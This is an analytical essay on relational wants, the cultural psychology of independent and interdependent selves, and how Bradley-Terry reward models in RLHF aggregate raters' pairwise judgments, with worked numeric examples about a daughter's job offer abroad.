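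One way to tell a private preference from a relational want is to imagine that the parents of the woman with the job offer change their wishes, while the salary abroad and the parents' health stay the same. If what she wants changes too, her want is relational.

### Five reasons for staying at home

Suppose she turns the job down. She could have done so for at least five different reasons.

She may care about her parents' wellbeing. For example, her father may be ill and she may want him to have someone nearby. If he sincerely told her to go, she would still want to stay, because she is concerned about his health, not his opinion. Her want is generous, but it is a private preference, and she could report all of it on her own. The case is less clear if she wants to spare him disappointment, since that depends on his wishes.

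A daughter may want a job only if her parents approve of it, which makes her preference conditional. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses preferences of this kind to explain social norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She argues that people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they expect enough others to follow it and believe that those others expect them to follow it too. Bicchieri is writing about rules that whole groups follow, but one person's preference can have the same structure. The daughter can report her conditional preference without knowing what her parents think. If she has to give a single answer, she must guess their view, and her answer will combine that guess with her own preference.

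The parents' approval may in turn depend on what she wants. They would be glad to see her go if she wanted to, and she would want to go only if they were glad. Her going happily and her staying contentedly would then both be consistent with everything the three of them could say separately. Formal models of interdependent wants have to deal with this circularity.

Duty is another possibility. The economist Amartya Sen, in *Rational Fools* (1977), distinguished commitment from sympathy. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you feel sick, your concern is sympathy. If it makes you feel no worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to act, your concern is commitment. In the clearest cases, a committed person chooses an option she expects to leave her worse off than another would. The woman may expect to be happier abroad, even allowing for how much she would worry, and still stay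 because she thinks a daughter should. Her commitment is relational because it comes from her role, whereas a commitment to boycotting a company need not be.

Sen objected that economists used a single ranking of options to represent a person's choices, her welfare and her view of what she ought to do. Here the ranking by welfare puts going first, and the ranking by duty puts staying first. She could report both rankings on her own if someone asked her about each. If someone asked only which answer was better, she would have to decide which ranking to use.

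A family can also want something together. Suppose the woman's brother also has an offer abroad, and after a long talk the family wants one sibling to go and the other to stay with the parents. Before the talk, each sibling would have said "I'd like to go," and acting on those answers would have sent both abroad. Once the family has a plan, any member can report it alone. Hernandez and Iyengar, in *What Drives Whom?*, propose that people from cultures that stress interdependence are more "collectively agentic", while people from cultures that stress independence tend to see action as coming from the self.

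The last possibility is that she is staying only to avoid a row. She still wants to go, and would leave tomorrow if her parents stopped minding. She can report this private preference best when she is alone, because she may not dare to admit it in front of them. A method that included her parents could easily record their wish as hers. This is a serious argument for asking people in private, and any remedy for the structural problem has to take it into account.

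| Why she stays | What would change | What she can report alone |
|---|---|---|
| She cares how her parents get on | She would want to go if her father recovered | All of it |
| She wants whatever they approve of | She would want to go if they approved | The condition, but not the outcome until she knows their view |
| She thinks a daughter should | She would go if she came to think her duty allowed it | What she would enjoy and what she thinks right, as separate answers |
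| The family wants it together | She would want to go if the family changed its plan | The plan, once the family has made one |
| She wants to avoid a row | She wants to go already, and would if nobody minded | All of it, probably more honestly than in company |

Real motives often mix these reasons, and someone who knew only that she had stayed could not tell them apart. The table also shows that asking people alone is only part of the problem. A person asked alone could fully report two of the five reasons, and could report two more if allowed to say "it depends" or answer two questions. Only the joint want and the circular version of the conditional want require a conversation.

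### Independent and interdependent selves

Relational wants matter more to developers if they are common, and *Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991) makes the best-known argument that they are. It distinguishes two cultural models of the person. In the independent model, which it associates with much of the United States and Western Europe, a person is separate from others and acts mainly on inner thoughts, feelings and wishes. In the interdependent model, people see themselves as part of their relationships and base their behavior largely on what they think the others in those relationships think and feel. The paper associates this model with Japan and other Asian cultures, as well as Africa, Latin America and much of southern Europe.

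Markus and Kitayama's "Culture and the Self" includes some descriptions of the interdependent self that closely match wants defined by relationships. In its account, other people's goals may become so prominent that a person experiences them as personal goals. In other cases, a person's own goals stay distinct but can't be satisfied unless the other person's are. The paper also describes maturity in interdependent cultures as the ability to control one's own wishes for the sake of the relationship. Japanese parents praise a child who cooperates willingly as *sunao*, a word that doesn't imply the child has given up part of the self.

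One of their illustrations is a host making a sandwich for a friend. An American host asks whether the friend wants turkey, salami or cheese, because he assumes the friend has a preference and should get to express it. A Japanese guest might be bewildered and say "I don't know." He would expect a good host to remember that he likes turkey and simply make it. Like the American host, an assistant that shows a user two answers and asks which is better relies on the user to have a preference and state it.

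The illustration is invented, but Markus and Kitayama also review experiments. Shweder and Bourne asked people in India and the United States to describe close acquaintances. Of the American descriptions, 46% were free of context, as in "He is selfish", compared with 20% of the Indian ones. Indian respondents were more likely to say how someone behaved with guests or in a quarrel, regardless of class, education or literacy. Joan Miller told people about a lawyer who left his injured motorcycle passenger at a hospital and went on to court. The passenger died. Americans explained this by the lawyer's character 36% of the time and by circumstances, such as his duty to be in court, 17% of the time. For Indians, the figures were 15% and 32%.

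Cousins gave American and Japanese students a version of the self-description test that Atari and colleagues later adapted for GPT. As usual, the Americans listed more personality traits. But when Cousins asked the students to describe themselves at home, at school or with friends, the Japanese listed more traits than the Americans. The Japanese students evidently had inner qualities to report, and reported them more readily when the question specified a setting.

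All this evidence concerns how people describe and explain one another rather than what they want. The most relevant study, by Miller, Bersoff and Harwood, found that Indians were much more likely than Americans to regard responding to others' needs as an objective moral obligation. That is evidence about duty, and so about commitment, but it doesn't show that Indians' wishes change with those of their relatives.

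Markus and Kitayama describe the two models as general tendencies of a culture as a whole, and suspect that the independent model best fits White, middle-class American men of Western European descent. They say the models cannot specify how a particular person sees herself, because gender, religion, class and personal history also matter. They do not claim that interdependent people lack private thoughts or a sense of making their own decisions. They add that interdependent people attend mainly to family and other members of their own group, and expect their consideration to be returned. So the theory gives no reason to think that a Japanese rater would adjust her wants to suit a stranger who had asked an assistant for advice.

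### Liking one pen and taking another

In *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*, Savani, Markus and Conner (2008) later tested whether people everywhere choose what they say they like. They asked middle-class students in Mumbai and northern California how much they liked everyday goods such as cups, shirts and pens, and recorded which item each student took.

Indian students formed preferences as readily as the Americans. They rated 72 items at about the same speed, and when they saw the items again they gave 60% of them the same rating, against 63% for the Americans. But the Indians took longer to choose, averaging 4.3 seconds to pick one item out of four, against 3.8 for the Americans.

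In the next experiment, 30 students from each country rated 64 items from 1 to 4, then imagined choosing one item from each of 16 sets of four. The Americans chose their top-rated item 73% of the time and the Indians 63%. These percentages are hard to interpret because similar items will often tie on a four-point scale. The researchers also ranked the items in each set, giving tied items their average rank. The chosen items had an average rank of 2.19 for Americans and 2.36 for Indians, where 1 is the best possible and random picking would average 2.5.

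The experiment with real pens is more convincing. Each student rated five pens on six questions, then chose one to keep. Of the 49 Americans, 84% took the pen they had rated highest, compared with 62% of the 60 Indians. The Indians' ratings were more spread out than the Americans', so a lack of clear favourites cannot explain the gap. The researchers also tested whether modesty kept Indians from taking the most expensive-looking pen. Among another 102 Indian students, a pen's estimated price did not predict whether a student chose it.

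Two further experiments tested whether students cared about choosing at all. In one, the experimenter let some students keep the pen they picked but gave others a different one instead. In the other, he picked a pen for some of the students. The Americans liked their pens less when they hadn't chosen them, while the Indians liked them equally either way.

Savani and colleagues conclude that many Indians follow a model in which acting well means responding to other people's expectations, sometimes by holding back one's own preferences. Their follow-up work makes the simplest form of this conclusion harder to accept. Indian students chose with a friend watching, chose in pairs with a friend, or chose a pen for a friend, and none of these conditions significantly changed how closely choices followed ratings. If the students' choices had depended on what their friends wanted, a friend's presence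 should presumably have made some difference. Related research by members of the team suggests another explanation, that Indian students gave more weight to how practical an item was, which has nothing to do with relationships.

The experiments therefore show that an Indian student's liking for a pen is a weaker guide to which pen he takes. They don't show that other people's wishes explain the choices that liking doesn't. Most Indian students still took their favourite. The researchers limit their conclusions to everyday purchases by educated young people in cities, and say the results don't cover choices about career and marriage. On marriage, they cite a survey by Levine and others that asked people whether they would marry someone who had every quality they wanted but whom they did not love. About half of the Indians said yes, compared with 5% of the Americans. This suggests the gap could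 be larger for serious decisions, though a person might marry without love for many reasons besides the family's wishes.

A later study, *When norms loom larger than the self* (Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2015), examined other people's expectations more directly. It found that Americans and Indians alike thought most people would disapprove of someone who chose mainly by personal preference. According to a researcher's account published by NTU (2017), a Singapore university, participants said how much they liked various products, the researchers varied how much they drew attention to social norms, and then the participants chose. Drawing attention to norms made the Indians' choices less consistent with their stated preferences but did not affect the Americans' choices. In Bicchieri's terms, both groups believed that others expected something of them, but only the Indians' choices depended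 on it. This is the best evidence here for conditional wants, though it involves the expectations of people in general and not those of a parent.

Such differences also appear within a single country. Savani and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which choosing a pen made middle-class European Americans like it more but had no such effect on working-class ones. *Social Class Differences in Consumer Choices* (2016) reports that working-class people are more sensitive to others' choices than middle-class people are. A pool of American raters may therefore include some of the variation that critics look for in other countries.

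### Connection with AI and control over it

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Markus co-wrote, applied the theory of the two selves to AI. The researchers first asked 373 people to choose which of seven pictures showed the ideal balance of influence between a person and the surrounding world, including other people and social norms. Chinese respondents preferred more influence from the surroundings than European American or African American respondents did.

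The main survey had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese respondents, all recruited online. Each read a description of one of six imagined AI systems, such as one that runs a home or helps people learn. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control what the AI does, and how important it was to feel a connection with it. They also chose between nine pairs of descriptions, such as an AI with little autonomy or one with autonomy. Scores on these pairs ran from 1 to 2, and a low score meant that the person wanted an AI with little influence of its own.

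| Average answer | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 0.05 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 0.17 |
| AI with influence of its own (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 0.33 |

The effect size η² is the share of variation in people's answers associated with their group. It was 5% for control, so nearly all the variation was within groups, and 17% for connection. African Americans did not differ significantly from European Americans on control, and fell between European Americans and Chinese respondents on connection and on the AI's influence. Chinese respondents still rated control well above the midpoint of the scale, so they wanted connection as well as control.

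The results held after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. The adjustment was needed partly because 70% of the Chinese respondents were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. But the researchers used newly devised questions, with one each for control and connection, and respondents did not use an actual system. A person who likes the idea of a connection with an AI may not like a chatbot that tries to form one.

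The study supports the sampling claim, since developers who ask only European Americans could evidently miss something that many Chinese people want. It gives much less support to the structural claim. Every respondent answered alone and online, with no apparent difficulty saying how much connection they wanted. Someone can want to feel connected to an AI regardless of what her family thinks, so this want is a private preference, even if she learned it from an interdependent culture.

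### Doubts about two kinds of self

The psychologist David Matsumoto argues in *Culture and self* (1999) that the evidence for Markus and Kitayama's theory never tested it. According to the theory, a culture shapes how its members see themselves, which in turn shapes how they think and feel. The studies cited for it compared people in two countries and found a difference in how they thought or felt, but didn't measure either the culture or how the participants saw themselves. Anyone who treats the difference as support for the theory has to assume that culture and self-view produced it.

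Of the 18 studies Matsumoto knew of that compared individualism and collectivism in the United States and Japan, 17 gave little or no support to the usual view that Americans are individualist and Japanese are collectivist. Some found that the Japanese were more individualist. Several studies that measured independent and interdependent selves directly also found no difference between the two countries, or the opposite of the difference the theory predicted. Matsumoto suggested that everyone has several ways of seeing themselves, and that culture and situation affect which one is active.

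Most of these studies used questionnaires, often with university students. People who rate their own independence probably compare themselves with those around them, which would hide differences between countries. Matsumoto considered whether the questionnaires were at fault and concluded they were not, because different researchers using different methods had found similar results. His case is strong for Japan, the subject of most of his review, but he says little about India, where the pen experiments took place.

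Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier pooled a much larger body of research in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (2002). On average, European Americans valued personal independence more, and felt less duty to their groups, than people elsewhere. But they were no more individualist than African Americans or Latinos, and no less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans. Among Asian populations, only the Chinese were both much less individualist and much more collectivist than European Americans. These findings fit Matsumoto's results for Japan and make the Chinese differences in Ge and colleagues' survey less surprising, but they also mean that those differences can't be generalized to Asia as a whole.

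One reply is that surveying individuals is the wrong way to study culture. Savani and colleagues say they treat their models of agency as shared ideas and practices rather than as traits that vary from person to person. They say people may follow these ideas and practices without endorsing them in a questionnaire. An American who never describes himself as independent is still regularly asked to choose in shops, schools and offices. This view of culture is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute and much less useful for predicting what any one person wants.

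Vignoles and colleagues, in *Beyond the "East–West" Dichotomy* (2016), kept the idea that selves differ across cultures but replaced the single contrast between independent and interdependent selves with seven. They developed a questionnaire with 2,924 students in 16 countries, then tested it on 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. The seven contrasts include whether people decide for themselves or are receptive to others' influence, rely on themselves or on others, express themselves or keep harmony, and put their own interests or their commitments to others first. Some of Markus and Kitayama's predictions held up, but cultural groups were typically independent in some ways and interdependent in others. The mixture varied with a country's wealth and religious heritage as well as its individualism.

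The woman's possible reasons for staying at home roughly match several of these contrasts. If she wants whatever her parents approve of, she is receptive to influence. If she stays out of duty, she puts commitment to others first, though she may have made that decision by herself. If she stays to avoid an argument, she puts harmony ahead of expressing herself. A single score for individualism would not distinguish these reasons, and neither would an assistant that knew only her country of origin.

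## What a reward model assumes about the people it learns from

The woman with the job offer could stay at home for any of five reasons, but a developer can't tell which one applies from a click on "settle it with your parents first." The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns such clicks into scores, is still the most common basis for training reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The formula makes assumptions about the people who click, and only some of those assumptions cause problems for relational wants.

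### From clicks to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer to a request a score, r. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on the method, compares this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate the chance that one will beat the other. Only gaps matter, so adding ten to every score would leave the probabilities the same.

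To train the reward model, the developer adjusts it to reduce a quantity called the loss, added up over all the judgments:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the two scores together or reverse them. If many raters judge the same pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A equals the share of raters who chose it, p. The best-fitting gap between the scores is then log(p / (1 − p)).

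Training an assistant directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, still relies on this formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this direct method replaces explicit scores with implicit ones and still has the problem of combining many people's judgments.

### What the formula takes for granted

Giving each answer one score implies that people's preferences follow a consistent order, but they don't always. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, notes that preferences can form a cycle when a different consideration decides each comparison. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. For example, a rater comparing advice about a job offer might prefer "take the job" to "talk to your parents first" because it is clearer, "talk to your parents first" to a list of pros and cons because it is warmer, and the list to "take the job" because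 it is more cautious.

The formula also treats judgments as independent of each other, because the loss adds them up as separate observations. When an OpenAI contractor ranked four answers to a request, the ranking became six pairs, even though all six came from one person's reading of that request. The formula doesn't allow for a rater who would change her choice after hearing her sister's.

The formula has no term for who is judging or what that person's relations want. A term for the judge is easy to add. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) give each person a separate Bradley-Terry model with their own scores, then study how to combine them when a system's decisions affect more than one person. This captures differences between people, but each person's scores still don't depend on what anyone else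 wants.

Finally, the formula treats disagreement as noise. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) say that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of one underlying truth. On a milder reading, each answer has a basic appeal, plus a random amount that differs from person to person. People then differ, but not systematically, so a rater who favours the family on one question is no more likely than other raters to do so on the next. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the more realistic situation, in which each rater has a stable set of scores and the developer fits a single set to everyone's choices.

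Engineers do not take these assumptions literally. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, and Halpern and colleagues accept that the method has succeeded on tasks where raters mostly agree. The doubts concern questions like the one about the job abroad.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three further assumptions behind the use of raters' choices: that each person has a preference between the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining the choices recovers the truth when people disagree. Most criticism has been about the third, but the structural claim is more about the first, whether people already have a preference when asked for one.

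### A relational want written as a number

The next three examples use invented numbers for what families want, to show what the formula can and cannot represent.

Suppose that going abroad is worth v1 to the daughter for its own sake, compared with staying, and v2 to her parents. Each side also feels half of the other's overall satisfaction, U:

U1 = v1 + 0.5 × U2

U2 = v2 + 0.5 × U1

Each equation depends on the other, but substituting one into the other gives a single solution, U1 = (v1 + 0.5 × v2) / 0.75. If going is worth +1 to her and −3 to her parents, U1 is −0.67. She would have gone if she had considered only her own stake, and her concern for them reverses the choice. Her want is relational, since it shifts with her parents' wishes alone:

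| What her going is worth to her parents (v2) | Her overall satisfaction (U1) | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.67 | Stay |
| −2 | 0 | Either |
| −1 | +0.67 | Go |
| 0 | +1.33 | Go |

Relational wants can therefore be written as utilities. In the first row, the daughter could answer a pairwise question by herself, and a reward model could record her choice correctly. But the record would contain only that row of the table, not the rule that produced it, so her choice would look the same as that of a woman who dislikes foreign cities.

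Writing the want this way has two limits. If both sides felt all of each other's satisfaction instead of half, the equations would have no solution with these stakes. Half-weights also always give exactly one solution, so they can't describe the circular case, in which she could either go happily or stay contentedly.

### Context that the request leaves out

The woman's message says that her parents expect her to stay near them, but not whether they would give their blessing if she asked. Raters have to fill in the rest. Suppose half of them imagine parents who would agree and half imagine parents who would stay opposed:

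| What the raters imagine | Share choosing "take the job" | Best-fitting reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who would agree | 90% | +2.20 |
| Parents who would stay opposed | 20% | −1.39 |
| Not recorded, all raters pooled | 55% | +0.20 |

The raters clearly prefer opposite answers in the two situations, but the pooled score shows a slight preference for "take the job".

Later training can magnify a slight preference. In the idealized version that Halpern and colleagues describe, the assistant's original odds of giving one answer over another are multiplied by e^(β × gap), where β measures how strongly training favors high scores and the gap is the difference between the two answers' scores. If the answers were equally likely at first and β is 10, a gap of 0.20 makes the assistant say "take the job" 88% of the time. It would give this advice just as often to a woman whose parents would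 stay opposed, although only 20% of the raters who pictured her situation agreed with it.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information hidden context, which they define as anything that affects raters' choices but does not reach the reward model. Their definition covers the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied and even the day of the week, and it also covers the imagined parents.

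The researchers tested the effect on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which people compared some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. At first, omitting the criterion made little difference, because a reward model could infer it from the request. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the other one.

The researchers then trained reward models and gave them 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to requests designed to trick a chatbot. The reward model trained on harmlessness alone scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of pairs, the one trained on helpfulness alone in 52%, and the one trained on both in 25%. Hidden context can have serious effects, but the researchers had to hide it deliberately, which suggests a fairly simple defence. If the woman's message said what her parents thought, the reward model could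 learn to score answers accordingly. That wouldn't help users who don't mention their parents' view or don't know it. The experiment also concerned two official criteria, and nobody has yet measured how much raters' guesses about other people's families affect their choices.

### Two siblings asked separately

A brother and sister are each choosing between Toronto and Melbourne, and they care only about ending up in the same city. Living in the same city is worth 1 to each of them, and living apart is worth 0. If someone asks the sister which city she prefers, and she has no idea what her brother will choose, each city is worth 0.5 to her, so she picks at random, as does he. Over many such pairs, the choices split evenly, and the reward gap between the cities is zero.

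A gap of zero would also be correct for two people who did not care where they lived. An assistant that relied on it and picked a city at random for each sibling would put them in different cities half the time. If the siblings were asked together, they could say that they want to live in the same city.

Asking the siblings separately is only part of the problem. The question also offered each of them a city, when they cared about the combination of cities. If it had asked whether both should live in Toronto or one in each city, either sibling could have answered alone, and the reward model would have recorded a large gap. A private question about combinations would still not settle which city to choose, since both matching outcomes are equally good. To settle that, the siblings have to talk, or one of them has to go first. Asking people together is one of the remedies discussed later.

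More flexible response options would help less than one might expect. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, people compared pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour, and could mark the two as equally good or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out the pairs people couldn't compare. Under those rules, a sibling's answer of "either, as long as it's the same one" would have been recorded as a tie or dropped.

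### Pooled scores as an election

A reward model represents all its raters with a single set of scores, so training one amounts to holding a vote among them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the voting rule is the Borda count, meaning that the model ranks answers by the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers each one to the alternatives.

The loss is lowest when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its real average win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering the answer's score would reduce the loss. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so answers with higher scores also have higher real win rates. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry did.

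In their proofs, Siththaranjan and colleagues use three unnamed answers to show how this can go wrong. The table below gives the answers names from the job-abroad question but keeps the numbers, which show how much each answer is worth to three groups of raters:

| Answer | 60% of raters | 30% of raters | 10% of raters | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the job" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
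| "Talk to your parents first" | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| A list of pros and cons | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

"Take the job" has the highest average value and beats each other option by 60% to 40%. But "talk to your parents first" beats the list option by 90% to 10%, which gives it the highest Borda count and so the highest reward.

This result complicates the complaint that pooling favours individualist advice. The Borda count rewards answers that few people dislike, and Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring compromises over answers that divide people. Critics say these compromises are often bland. Advice to consult one's parents could well win because hardly anyone objects to it, even if most raters would rather say "take the job".

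The outcome also depends on which answers are compared. Without the list of pros and cons, "take the job" would win by 60% to 40%. With several versions of the list, "talk to your parents first" would win by more. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger with language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

A related problem arises when raters choose from longer lists. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine people guessing a stranger's favourite pet, with "dog" and "cat" equally likely. If someone adds "feline" to the list, the standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model cuts the chance of "dog" from a half to a third, although "feline" is another word for "cat". In their simulation, 60% of people preferred concise answers to verbose ones. Training on pairs produced a model that always wrote concisely, as intended, but training on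 choices from longer lists produced one that always wrote verbosely. They say the flaw does little harm with ordinary pairwise data.

Raters could also exploit a Borda count. Suppose the 60% who most want "take the job" falsely claimed to prefer the list to "talk to your parents first". The Borda count of "talk to your parents first" would fall from 0.60 to 0.40, and "take the job" would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters have this incentive but not that they act on it, and paid contractors who will never use the assistant have little reason to misreport their preferences.

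Pairwise judgments also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose two groups of raters each split evenly between two answers. In the first group, half the raters value the first answer 3 points more than the second, and the other half value it 1 point less. In the second group, half value it 1 point more and the other half 3 points less. The first answer is better on average for the first group and worse for the second, but both groups give the same judgments, so no method could tell them apart from the judgments alone. The researchers illustrate the harm with an assistant for college applicants whose mostly well-off users prefer not to hear about Pell Grants, American aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need them.

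The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give any answer any score. In practice, developers have only a few comparisons for each request and the model must generalize between requests, so its scores only approximate a Borda count. Developers can also change the rule without meaning to. If they collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority verdict, the result is closer to the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. "Take the job" would then come first because it wins both of its contests.

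No alternative rule would satisfy everyone. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, uses a theorem by Amartya Sen to argue that a model trained by vote cannot respect the private choices of more than one rater while also respecting unanimous preferences. The theorem applies to a single outcome shared by everyone, so it is less of an obstacle for an assistant that can advise users differently.

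### Two acceptable answers

A pairwise judgment without ties always has a winner, even when the rater would be happy with either answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people in Malaysia accept more than one answer. Malaysians often have good reasons to answer the same question differently. For example, they can date their country's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

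The researchers collected posts and podcast transcripts from Malaysian platforms and used the recurring topics to generate questions about subjects such as language, religion and work. Three language models each answered every question. Then 20 Malaysian participants marked answers as acceptable or unacceptable and briefly explained why. They could accept all three answers or none. Three randomly assigned participants judged the answers to each of the 107 questions in the final data, producing 963 ratings.

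For 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two answers each had the support of two or more of the three participants. Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases. For a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against the person's career. Chua and colleagues argue that keeping only the most accepted answer discards this "hidden consensus", and that recruiting more diverse raters would not solve the problem.

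The 79% figure shows that participants accepted answers fairly readily, but not that their judgments followed shared cultural outlooks. They accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each rating had been an independent random draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support.

The researchers tried to rule out indiscriminate acceptance by checking what share of each participant's accepted answers had majority support. The share ranged from 71% to 100% and was no lower for participants who accepted more answers. But accepting answers at random would give about 88%, so this check does not rule out indiscriminate acceptance either. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they had thought about the answers, though the paper gives only a few examples.

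The study also did not train a reward model, and its comparison between keeping one answer and keeping several does not quite match how a reward model works. If raters like two answers equally, the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores and discards neither. The study's single winners also depend partly on how the researchers broke ties, since 44 of the 107 questions had no unique winner. The answer labelled A won 57 questions and B only 36, even though participants accepted B slightly more often overall (220 times against 212).

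The accept-or-reject format still records something that pairwise judgments lose. If all the raters are happy with both "take the job" and "talk to your parents first", a forced choice between them might well split evenly. It would also split evenly if half the raters thought the first answer was terrible and the other half thought the second was. The reward gap is zero in both cases, but everyone would accept both answers in the first case, and only half would accept each answer in the second. A developer might reasonably let the assistant give either answer in the first case, and have it ask the woman more about her situation in the second.

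Chua and colleagues present the study as a diagnosis, not an estimate for Malaysia, which is fair given its 20 participants, 15 of them women and 15 with university degrees. The study also has little to do with relational wants, because participants judged the answers individually, mostly on public controversies, and did not have to say whether a parent's or friend's disagreement would have changed their minds.

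## The argument that pairwise ratings misrepresent relational wants

The formula behind reward models leaves out several things that matter to a family, but leaving something out is not the same as misrepresenting it. To show misrepresentation, critics need an argument about what raters do when they choose between two answers. It runs roughly like this:

1. Developers who use RLHF treat raters' judgments as evidence of what people want.
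2. A judgment that a rater makes alone, about one pair of answers, reports a private preference.
3. Many people's wants are relational.
4. So the trained model misrepresents what those people want.

None of the critics discussed here makes the argument in exactly this form. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They criticise a cluster of views they call preferentist, including the idea that an AI system serves one person by satisfying her preferences and many people by satisfying their combined preferences. They treat many topics briefly and say they do not aim to prove any single thesis. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) applies the complaint to groups. Li writes that preferences often concern individuals, but AI may have to work in places such as hospitals, where nurses and physicians share some professional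 principles and differ in what they focus on.

### Judging an answer without wanting it

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that raters usually make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, much as a vegetarian meat inspector can tell a good cut of beef from a bad one without wanting to eat either. In the 2017 experiments with video clips, people judged how well a program did its task, and OpenAI's contractors judged how well an answer followed instructions. Neither group was judging what would be good for themselves, or even what would be good for the user all things considered. On this view, developers use preferences as data from which a model can learn a standard such as helpfulness, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is misconceived to describe RLHF, as people usually do, as a way to match human preferences.

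If raters mostly apply a developer's standard rather than express their own preferences, the argument starts from a false description of most ratings. A contractor in Manila who would never leave her own parents could still choose the answer that tells a user to take a job far from home, because it answers the question more directly. Her choice would not be evidence of her own wants, so it could not misrepresent them. The objection would then have to be to the developer's standard. A developer who defines a helpful answer as one that serves the user has already decided that the user's wishes come first, whoever does the rating.

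Some raters are asked about their own wants. OpenAI's rule for borderline cases came close to this by asking what the rater would rather receive. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers asked people which of two answers they would prefer to receive, and kept 821 judgments from 87 participants. Ten participants repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test their models. Ten people are too few for precise figures, but the result is a problem for the argument, which assumes that a rater has a settled want to report. When a preference is slight, the rater may often have no settled want, relational or not.

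Lambert leaves open whether preferences collected at work carry over to users, and whether judging pair after pair changes what raters prefer. He also says that the practical aim of RLHF has drifted from matching human preferences toward making models more effective for users. A developer with that aim may not treat ratings as evidence of anybody's wants. But the assistant still has to advise the woman with the job offer, and its advice will rest on some assumption about what she wants.

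### What a rater is for

Whether ratings count as evidence of what people want depends on the job developers give raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three such jobs: extension, evidence and authority. The strength of the argument differs among them.

Under extension, a rater stands in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. She should choose as they would, and they can overrule her whenever they disagree. A suitable question for her would be "Which best fits company policy?" Coyne reads OpenAI's InstructGPT project this way. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. When choosing raters, they set a rough threshold of 75% agreement with their own judgments.

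Ratings collected under a company's guidelines are evidence of what the company wants. If the model then tells daughters to follow their own wishes, the individualism comes from the guidelines and the designers' sample judgments. Contractors from forty different countries who followed the same guidelines faithfully would produce much the same model. Coyne therefore calls worries about unrepresentative raters "misplaced" here. Critics would do better to ask what entitles the designers to decide. Coyne thinks they may reasonably settle matters of style, but warns that extension can be elitist and paternalistic because it leaves decisions to an arbitrary few.

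Raters may also take on this role without being told to. According to *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), paid raters have an incentive to give the ratings they expect their mostly Western employers to want, even when they come from many countries and the instructions are vague. This could help explain how a group of contractors with few Americans in it trained a model with Western-looking values. But this argument rests on incentives and does not show how many raters behave this way.

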